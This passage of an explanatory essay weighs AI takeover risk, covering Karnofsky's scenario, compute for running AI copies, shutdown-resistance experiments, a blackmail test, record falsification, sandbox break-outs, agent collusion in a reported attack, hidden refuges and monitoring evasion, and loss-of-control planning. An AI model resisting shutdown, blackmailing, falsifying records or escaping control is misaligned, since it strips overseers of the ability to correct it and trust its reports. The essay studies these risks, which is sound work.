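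The training figure looks far too high if human-level AI arrives soon. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that training xAI's Grok 4, one of the largest runs of 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Dividing that figure in the same way gives about 160,000 copies running for a year, which is closer to the workforce of one big technology company than to the population of a country. Karnofsky pointed out that his numbers would be larger if human-level AI arrived later, which implies that they would be smaller if it arrived sooner.

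However, AIs could also run on chips other than the ones that trained them. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 10^15 FLOP per second, enough to run ten of Karnofsky's copies. Early in 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's AI chips were equivalent to about 15 million H100s. Those chips could have run 150 million copies if all of them had worked at full speed on nothing else, which never happens in practice. The stock has been doubling in less than a year, so several hundred million copies is a fair guess for the whole world's hardware in the near future, but not for any single company's.

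Such a population would also be impossible to overlook. Running 300 million copies would take 30 million H100s, which at up to 700 watts each would draw up to 21 gigawatts before cooling, about the output of 20 large nuclear reactors. Karnofsky concedes that if everyone could see what the AIs were up to, people could attack or shut down the few areas that hold most of the servers. His argument therefore depends on the AIs being able to run outside those areas.

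### Places out of reach

Karnofsky suggests several kinds of refuge for the AIs. People allied with the AIs might own the servers on their behalf. A company might own them and wrongly believe that the AIs on them were doing its work. Alternatively, military equipment or a government might defend the site. He expects outsiders could tell that the AIs wanted autonomy and were doing some unethical things, but be unsure how serious the threat was. Eventually, attacking the site might look as unattractive as attacking a small country does today.

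He doesn't think keeping human-level AI scarce would keep people safe, either. If there were few AIs and plenty of ordinary computers, an AI that escaped would have little competition for server space.

The argument is weakest on how a hidden refuge would grow. A refuge small enough to escape notice couldn't hold enough copies to make the argument frightening, since even 10,000 H100s would run at most 100,000. Running tens of millions of copies would take chip deliveries and a power supply too large to hide. The AIs would have to expand the refuge that much before anyone acted, or find a protector willing to shelter them openly. Hardware that needs less power per copy would make this easier.

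Karnofsky also answers the common objection that AIs without bodies couldn't be dangerous. He replies that they could recruit people, operate machines remotely and make money. He asks readers to imagine an enormous population of highly skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. Unlike those humans, however, AIs start out on computers that people own and can unplug.

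Others expect a balance of power, because many companies and governments will have AI. Karnofsky thinks this won't help if AIs with different owners would rather coordinate with one another than with people. So far, the evidence of collusion comes from agents made by the same developer. AIs that stayed loyal to their owners would also make a takeover by the rest much harder.

The last objection is that people would see warning signs and act. Karnofsky expects some warnings, but notes that revolutions and civil wars have them too, and that people start fighting very quickly once they see a chance to win together. The agents that rushed to join the attack on Hugging Face are some evidence that AIs could join in that quickly, although those agents were not waiting for a chance to be free of OpenAI.

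### Whether models resist being stopped

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research ran the most thorough experiments on whether models resist being shut down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, by the philosopher David Thorstad (2026), examines these experiments in detail. Schlatter's team gave 13 leading models a list of maths problems to solve one at a time. Partway through, they told each model that asking for the next problem would shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

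These models had instructions to finish a task and none to accept shutdown. When the researchers added an instruction to accept shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% when the instruction specified that it should accept shutdown even if this interfered with its task, and to 2% when the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction".

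A team at Google DeepMind then clarified the strengthened instructions by telling three leading models how to shut themselves down, and the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when the team explained that the models were being shut down so they could be wiped and replaced by a more capable system. A model trying to preserve itself should have resisted more after hearing that. The results suggest that much of the original resistance came from models trying to finish their work under confusing orders.

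Thorstad concludes that the experiments are weak evidence for catastrophe because they cover one task, in which nothing harmful was at stake, and he attributes most of the problem to one model, Grok 4. That last reason is less convincing than the others because it leaves out what happened without an explicit order, when all three of the most capable models resisted. More capable models are the ones that matter for a takeover. A rate of 2% isn't always negligible either, since it would leave about 24 agents running out of 1,200, the number on OpenAI's message board in July.

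The model's behavior in Anthropic's 2025 test of Claude 4 is harder to explain by unclear orders. The model read fictional emails from which it could infer that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5pm and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. This situation was also invented, and it gave the model an unusually convenient threat to use.

There is also a theoretical argument that resistance should be common. The philosopher Elliott Thornley considers an AI that can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or press it itself. A simplified version needs only expected values. Let U be the value to the AI of carrying on, P the value of being shut down, g the chance that someone presses the button if the AI leaves it alone, and f the lower chance if it interferes. Interfering then improves the AI's prospects by

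(g − f)(U − P).

An AI gains from interfering with its shutdown whenever it would rather carry on than stop, and almost any unfinished task gives it a reason to prefer that. If it doesn't mind interfering, any gain is enough reason to do it. If it does mind, it interferes only when the gain is greater than its aversion. Suppose carrying on is worth 100 to it and stopping is worth 60, and interfering cuts the chance of shutdown from 90% to 10%. The gain is 0.8 × 40 = 32, so an aversion greater than 32 would keep it from interfering.

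Preferences can also depend on what people ask for. Thorstad's dog would rather eat the things it finds on walks, but it drops them when told to. An AI might prefer to continue its work unless somebody asks it to stop. Thorstad adds that an AI with many goals, including some concern for people, would often have reason to accept shutdown if its actions were leading to disaster. It is uncertain whether training reliably produces such an AI, just as it is uncertain whether training reliably produces an honest one.

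### What rogue AI has and hasn't done

In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (2026), Oliver Sourbut distinguishes breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. In October he wrote that AIs had already broken in and broken out, and that full escape and insider infiltration "remain hypothetical but perhaps nearby".

An AI can break into other people's computers, or break out of the environment meant to confine it, while its developer is still able to turn it off. OpenAI's agents did both in July, but the models kept running on OpenAI's hardware, so OpenAI could stop them. After a full escape, a copy would be running where its developer couldn't reach it. Palisade's copying tests showed that agents can carry out part of such an escape when someone tells them to and the target machines are poorly defended.

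With insider infiltration, the AI would stay where its owner put it and use its trusted position to work against the organisation. The owner could still turn it off, but might rely on the AI itself to know whether that was necessary. The agents that got into OpenAI's research cluster on 19 July briefly had some of an insider's power.

Fortune (2026) reports that in tests by the AI Security Institute, agents running on Anthropic's Mythos model also created fake profiles, attacked service providers and wiped the evidence. But some experts object to calling any of this rogue behaviour. In Loughborough University's *AI models 'escaping' test lab isn't evidence of rogue AI*, a cybersecurity expert warns against treating an AI's capability as evidence of intent.

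An AI's intent makes little difference to the design of an off switch at first, because the switch must also work on a system that keeps going by mistake. Later, intent matters a great deal, because an AI that is trying to survive will prepare for being shut down, while one that merely pursues its task too hard will stop when the machine does.

### When switching off costs too much

A slower obstacle needs no resistance from any AI. People may keep the switch and find that they can't afford to use it.

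A software failure on 19 July 2024 gives some idea of the disruption that turning off a widely used AI could cause. CrowdStrike, an American security company, sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed treatment. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in less than 80 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand, which took days. Parametrix, an insurer, estimated the direct losses of the largest American companies at $5.4 billion.

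That accident involved one program on less than 1% of Windows computers, and their users still knew how to do their jobs. An organisation that has let AI run its affairs for years might not recover so easily. The heirs of the furniture wholesaler could switch off its AI in a minute, but they would be left with a warehouse, contracts that change every few days, and nobody who knew the suppliers.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) counts this kind of overdependence as accidental loss of control. It includes cases in which people lose the skills they need to survive without AI or can't collectively decide to turn it off, as the theory of gradual disempowerment predicts. An AI with its own aims would benefit from this dependence without having to defend itself against being turned off.

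Societies can reduce their dependence on AI, though. Hospitals keep generators in case the power fails, and a bank could similarly keep enough trained staff to make essential payments without AI. Gruetzemacher favours such preparations, including more secure food and medicine supplies, partly because leaders are more likely to order a shutdown if they know the harm will be manageable. He also thinks these preparations might deter an AI that was considering a takeover.

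### Plans for a loss of control

Planners first have to decide how bad an incident is. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, reviewed 130 works for Apollo Research and found 40 scenarios of lost control, only 12 of them concrete enough to put a cost on. They distinguish three degrees:

- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain. Its cost stays below about $1.4 billion, a threshold they adapted from an American assessment of national risks.
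- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

The scheme is poorly suited to judging a gradual takeover. The researchers meant to rate scenarios separately for severity and for persistence, which is how hard the harm is to interrupt. But they had no separate data on persistence, so they used the same economic estimate for both. As a result, a permanent loss of control that did little economic damage can't be shown accurately on their chart. They also left human disempowerment out of the study. If AIs took over an economy and kept it running well, the measured damage might be smaller than that of the CrowdStrike outage.

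The advice from Stix and colleagues suits the scenario better. They expect society to reach a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could get, enough access and ability to cause a loss of control once something triggers it. The trigger could be a misaligned AI or an ordinary malfunction. Because nobody can yet measure an AI's dangerous abilities or inclinations well, they advise limiting where people deploy it and what it can access or do there.

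For accidents already under way, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers, like the halts that stop trading when a stock market plunges. Against an AI that is working to keep control, he recommends a planned escalation, from closer monitoring and isolation up to shutting down networks and, at the extreme, power supplies. People would also have to eliminate the threat before restoring services, or it could resume. They would be tempted to restore power sooner because hospitals and shops would need it.

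The options are poor in the worst case, where an AI has already spread around the world. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a study for RAND, Vermeer (2025) considered three that the United States might attempt alone and at short notice: disabling electronics with nuclear explosions high above the ground, shutting down the global internet, and releasing specialised AI tools to fight the rogue one. He found none reliable. The explosions could start a nuclear war, and losing the internet would badly disrupt essential services without necessarily stopping the AI. He concluded that governments should plan together beforehand and, above all, prevent such a situation. Vermeer left out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre, so his study doesn't show that people would be helpless against an AI they caught earlier.

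A government would also need to know who it was fighting. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises, participants played senior American officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Working out who was responsible was a key need, because it shapes how other countries respond. In July, OpenAI took nine days to recognise its own agents. A government that mistook an attack by AI agents for one by a rival state could cause an international crisis.

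### What the American bills would let government stop

Several bills before the US Congress would make it easier to stop an AI, but none is law. One is the AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced with Nathaniel Moran, a Republican (Rep. Lieu's office, *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch*, 2026). It would require the leading developers to maintain the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down advanced models if a catastrophe threatened. Developers could then stop a running system or withdraw a model that only they hold, but they could not recall copies that others already have.

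Three larger proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. This requirement would have done little about the Hugging Face attack, since most of the agents were copies of an unreleased model. The SAFE AI Act, still a draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies and let the government require limits on how fast AI's abilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.

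A legal power to shut down a model is less useful if using it would paralyse hospitals and banks. Regulators could test for this with drills, in which a developer suspends a widely used model for a few hours and its customers manage without it. If essential services kept working as the drills grew longer each year, people would have good reason to believe that they could still turn the AI off. If regulators began to cancel the drills because they were too disruptive, that would be among the clearest signs that people could no longer turn it off.

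## How likely the whole chain is

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky assumed that the AIs would coordinate against people. Anyone estimating the chance of a takeover has to estimate the probability of that step and all the others. Karnofsky noted in *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* that estimates of the risk from misaligned AI ranged from about 1% to about 99%. People disagree about the individual steps, but even those who agree on every step can get very different totals.

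### Multiplying the steps

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a takeover needs six steps and each has a 50% chance of happening. If the steps are independent, like coin tosses, the chance of all six is 0.5^6, or 1 in 64 (about 1.6%).

Now suppose the steps share a cause. There is a 50% chance that developers build highly capable misaligned AI. If they do, each step has a 90% chance, and if they don't, each has a 10% chance. Taken alone, every step is still 50% likely. But the chance of all six is now

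0.5 × 0.9^6 + 0.5 × 0.1^6 ≈ 27%.

That is about 17 times as high, even though the probability of each individual step is the same in both cases.

The total also depends far more on the shared cause than on any single step. Halving the probability of the shared cause to 25% halves the total, whereas lowering one step from 90% to 80% only reduces the total from 27% to 24%. For a reader who finds the second calculation more realistic, the most important question is therefore whether training will produce capable AI with dangerous aims.

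The real steps don't all depend equally on capable misaligned AI, which would make theft and collusion much more likely but would have less effect on whether an army replaces its helicopters. Some steps would also make others less likely. A spectacular bank theft, for example, would give the AIs money but make governments warier of giving them weapons. When one step makes another less likely, treating them as independent overestimates the probability of the whole chain.

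### Other routes to the same end

A single list of steps also leaves out ways to skip some of them. An AI that already controls a company's budget can skip the theft. If theft is one of six independent steps that each have a 50% chance, removing it doubles the chance of the whole chain, from 1.6% to 3.1%. In the example with a shared cause, removing it only raises the chance from 27% to about 30%, because the theft was likely to succeed anyway.

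People might lose control to AI by routes that share hardly any steps with Karnofsky's and don't require AIs to conspire to steal money. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the researcher Paul Christiano describes a world that uses AI to pursue measurable stand-ins for what people want. Companies maximise profit, eventually mostly by manipulating customers, capturing regulators, extorting and stealing. Police forces reduce complaints by suppressing them. Investors who try to use their wealth to change the world end up with advisers who only make them think they have succeeded.

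The chance that at least one route happens depends on how much the routes overlap. If three routes each have a 2% chance, the combined chance is 6% if no two can happen together, but only 2% if they all happen in the same circumstances. Routes that depend on the same careless deployment will tend to overlap.

### Carlsmith's estimate

The best-known attempt to put numbers on such an argument is Carlsmith's *Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?* (2021), written for Open Philanthropy. It divides the argument into six premises and gives each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true, so the probabilities can be multiplied even if the premises aren't independent.

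| Premise, by 2070 | Chance, given the earlier premises |
|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that beats the best humans at tasks that bring power, makes plans, and understands what power would do for it | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy it | 80% |
| Building a version that never seeks power in unintended ways is much harder than building one that does but still looks attractive to deploy | 40% |
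| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and have a high impact, such as over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% |
| That amounts to an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential | 95% |

Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities for the premises gives about 5%. He called this estimate "highly-unstable", and in May 2022 he added a note raising it to more than 10%. Reviewers who worked through the same premises reached totals from far below 1% to more than 75%, so the method helps locate disagreements but doesn't settle them.

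The estimate is now mainly of historical interest. AI has advanced quickly, and companies clearly want to deploy agents. If someone now treats the first two premises as certain and keeps Carlsmith's other figures, the result is just under 10%. Most of the remaining disagreement is about the next three premises. The Hugging Face attack is relevant to these because the agents sought access nobody meant them to have, but the damage was far below $1 trillion.

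Carlsmith also warned that splitting an argument into more steps tends to lower its overall probability, because people seldom give a step 99%, even when it follows almost automatically from the one before. Ten steps at 90% each come to only 35%. His own estimate covers sudden takeovers as well as gradual ones, so on his numbers a gradual takeover like the one in Karnofsky's story must be less likely than that estimate.

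### Steckler's objection and Karnofsky's reply

Steckler's case against a military takeover relies on the same multiplication, though he uses no numbers. He argues that the "compounding unlikelihood" of the necessary events makes the worst outcomes "improbable by default".

In 2023, a reader made a similar objection to Karnofsky, doubting that so many failures of caution would coincide. Karnofsky's answer, in the comments on *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, is probably also the strongest reply to Steckler. He argued that people will be tempted to drop their checks as AI improves and visible problems become rare. That temptation could weaken several safeguards at once. He also thought the whole sequence might take a few years or less, while good regulation of a new problem often takes much longer.

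Karnofsky's reply works well for steps that happen in offices, where better software makes people more tempted to delegate. It is less convincing for Steckler's physical obstacles, since more capable AI doesn't make warships wear out faster. Steckler also expects the delay to make people more alert, so later steps would become less likely as earlier ones became visible. The more the problems come to light, as many did in 2026, the stronger Steckler's argument is relative to Karnofsky's.

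### How far Cotra thinks the Hugging Face attack went

In late August 2026, Ajeya Cotra published an essay about five things she had got wrong before investigating the Hugging Face attack, including the number of agents involved and their efforts to falsify records. She wrote that, measured against the cheating researchers had documented six months earlier, the attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", with the AIs first taking over the AI company itself. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* quotes the passage and describes the reactions.

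Cotra's 50% meant that the agents' behavior was, judged by feel, halfway from an ordinary cheat on a test to a takeover. It is not a probability, and the chance of a takeover could still be small. The scale concerns how the agents were inclined to behave, such as how far they cooperated and how ambitious their aims were, more than whether they could defeat anyone. Steckler's obstacles would all lie in the remaining half.

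She suggests that another jump of the same size could motivate agents to maintain a hidden deployment inside an AI company. She expects the leading agents to be able to set one up within about six months, by the end of February 2027. She thinks it "plausible" that this could then escalate into a takeover, as the hidden agents recruited more capable models and weakened the company's monitoring. She doesn't give a date for the takeover.

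Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that public evidence doesn't rule out that the agents did something worse after 12 July, such as setting up a lasting hidden deployment at OpenAI or copying their own weights out of the company. He doubts that they did, because he thinks the consequences would be obvious by now. This possibility isn't evidence for a takeover, but it is a good reason to let outsiders examine the period that Cotra and her colleagues could not.

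Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, worries that AIs coordinate both better and much faster than people. The July attack supports his claim that they are faster. The evidence that AIs coordinate better is weaker, because the agents' cooperation often broke down.

### Amodei's warning about the internet

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that within 6–12 months (March to September 2027) a swarm of agents might be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet", a network of hijacked computers under common control. He was describing a swarm as misaligned as the one in July but more capable, and he thought it might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

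Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors. The second was that the Hugging Face attack had shown what a swarm might try to do if it had the ability. The first reason matters most for the date, but outsiders can't easily check it because much of the evidence is inside companies like his.

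In January, Amodei (2026) urged people in *The Adolescence of Technology* to avoid "doomerism", by which he meant both the belief that doom is inevitable and a quasi-religious way of thinking about AI risk. He already considered the risks serious, but by September his emphasis had changed and he wanted companies to slow down. He argued that current models, unlike those of 2023, were capable enough for researchers to learn a great deal from the extra time. Some investors dismissed such calls as an attempt by the leading companies to capture regulators. That is a reason to check his evidence, but his warning could still be correct even if it serves his company's interests.

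Many security experts found the prediction exaggerated. Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, quotes Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify, who thinks taking over the whole internet would be nearly impossible and very expensive because it consists of so many different networks and technologies. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security specialists, adds that an ordinary botnet costs little to run, whereas an AI swarm needs a model and computing power. A company that supplies the model can cut off the attackers' access, and attackers who use an open model still have to pay for computing power.

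Lee calls this "a clear leash". The leash would be weaker for agents running unnoticed on an AI company's own chips, where Cotra expects the trouble to begin. A swarm also might not need the whole internet. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel told Sabin that a swarm could already cause many billions of dollars in damage by compromising a few widely used software providers. Ortutay (2026), in *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, recalls the CrowdStrike failure of 2024, which showed how much depends on a few such companies.

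Even if Amodei's prediction came true, it would not by itself be an AI takeover, because a botnet could do immense damage while people still ran their companies, governments and armies. The botnet might also provoke the shutdowns that a patient AI would want to avoid.

### Official assessments of what AI can do

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI showed early signs of the abilities needed to cause a severe loss of control, but that these weren't yet advanced enough to cause one. Agents failed at longer tasks, lost track of their progress, and couldn't reliably complete key steps in copying themselves to new computers. To cause a severe loss of control, they would have to combine several such abilities over long periods in the real world. Bengio and colleagues also found too little evidence to say whether AI's existing abilities and inclinations would become that dangerous.

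In July, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) reached the same conclusion about current abilities in the *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, but they cite the February report for it, so this is hardly independent evidence. They sound more worried about some developments, mentioning agents that earn cryptocurrency to keep themselves running and "credible fears" that AIs may soon resemble invasive species in cyberspace. Such earnings don't prove that an agent can support itself for long, and none of the six agents in Masumori and colleagues' 12-week trial was able to. The contributors to the consensus met in May, before the Hugging Face attack.

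The attack made part of the February assessment look dated, since agents had now worked together on projects for days. In September, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced the first thematic brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly had set up in 2025. The brief assessed the attack. The panel's co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had all come together "in a real system, not a laboratory".

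These are the three conditions that the February report set out, but they were all present in an attack that people stopped within days. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also refused to treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI would stay controllable. Its most immediate lesson was that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked.

Bengio also chaired the February report and sat on the steering committee in Singapore. More than 100 people contributed to each of those two documents, so they reflect more than his opinion, but agreement among the three documents is weaker evidence than it would be if three separate groups had written them.

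### Whether the scenario distracts from nearer harms

Some researchers think the scenario gets too much attention, however likely it is. In 2023 Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues criticised an open letter that called for a pause in AI development. They argued that it dwelt on hypothetical dangers and ignored harm that companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers. Steckler objects on more tactical grounds. He thinks poorly controlled military AI already poses large threats well short of a takeover, and that officials who might act on those threats are likely to dismiss dramatic stories about rogue armies.

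Two former Anthropic safety researchers, by contrast, said publicly in September that possible threats to humanity's existence were getting too little attention, according to *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026).

These objections concern priorities, so they don't make a takeover any less likely. A 1% chance of losing control permanently could still justify a lot of work. Steckler argues that many remedies for the nearer threats would also reduce the risk of takeover, and better testing of military AI is a good example. But the overlap is incomplete. Research into whether a model is hiding long-term aims would do little for an exploited worker, so somebody has to decide how to divide spending between the nearer threats and takeover.

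### What a detailed story can show

People find a story more believable when it has more detail, even though each added detail makes the story less probable. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked a second group about the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a break in relations. The second group gave higher probabilities, although two events can't be more likely together than one of them is alone. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, which made the break easier to imagine.

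In Karnofsky's bank theft, AIs inside the bank switch off the alarm, the conspirators communicate in code, and they agree to divide the money. Each detail helps a reader picture the crime but also excludes similar crimes that would serve the AIs just as well, so the story's vividness is no reason to raise one's estimate of how likely it is.

Stories are more useful against claims of impossibility. If someone claims that AIs could never gain power without bodies, one account of how they might is enough to put the claim in doubt, provided that each step is possible and leads to the next. But a story can easily hide a gap between steps. Greg Notch of the security company Expel made this complaint about Amodei's swarm. He told Sabin that anyone can invent endless science-fiction plots without showing how to get "from the concept to reality".

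A story that sounds absurd can also be true. Platformer reports that after the investigators published their findings on the Hugging Face attack, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz said readers would have dismissed the same events in a work of fiction as "too on the nose".

### Scoring the 2023 story

Karnofsky never expected the details of his story to come true, so scoring it tests the picture behind it more than his skill as a forecaster. The opening stage, with its rude and unreliable chatbots, gets no credit because it largely described what was already happening in January 2023. The table covers what comes next, plus two later items that can already be compared with real events.

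| In the story | By early December 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| AI does much of the work of improving AI | Amodei describes this as the main cause of faster progress | Hit |
| Safety research falls behind | Investment in AI's abilities still outpaces safety work | Hit |
| Companies give AIs open-ended jobs, such as making money | Andon Labs has AIs running shops and a café | Hit |
| AIs fake data, and people adopt useless algorithms | Agents falsified records to fool a grader, but there is no known case of a sham algorithm in use | Partial hit |
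| AIs told to make money steal from bank accounts | One agent spent nearly worthless test tokens without permission | Miss so far |
| AIs manipulate the people who train them | Chatbots have flattered users, and a model tried blackmail in an invented test | Too vague |
| More training makes known incidents very rare | Companies disclosed many more incidents in 2026 | Miss so far |
| AI companies refuse to slow down for fear of rivals | Some leaders asked for a coordinated slowdown, but development continued | Mixed |
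| AIs work closely with politicians and plan military strategy | ChatGPT drafted a city ordinance, and Claude helped to select targets | Too vague |
| AIs conspire in code, after mass deployment | Hundreds cooperated during a test, mostly in readable language | Wrong in form and timing |

The predictions that clearly came true are mostly about what companies do. Someone who expected AI to be very useful and never to seek power could have made them just as well, so they give little reason to believe in the later stages. The prediction about faked data, which partly came true, is more informative because it concerns AIs deceiving whatever judges them.

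The most distinctive prediction in the early part of Karnofsky's story is that the number of incidents falls as AIs learn to hide. So far people have seen more incidents. The disclosures came partly from people looking harder, but they also show AIs that were careless about being seen. This counts against the claim that today's models are already as patient as those in the story. The last row is less reassuring, because large-scale cooperation arrived before most institutions had handed much authority to AI.

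Even if every early prediction came true, that would be only weak evidence that the scenario will end in AI takeover. Karnofsky himself compares studying today's AIs to testing a medicine only on mice, because today's AIs may lack the abilities that would make later ones dangerous.
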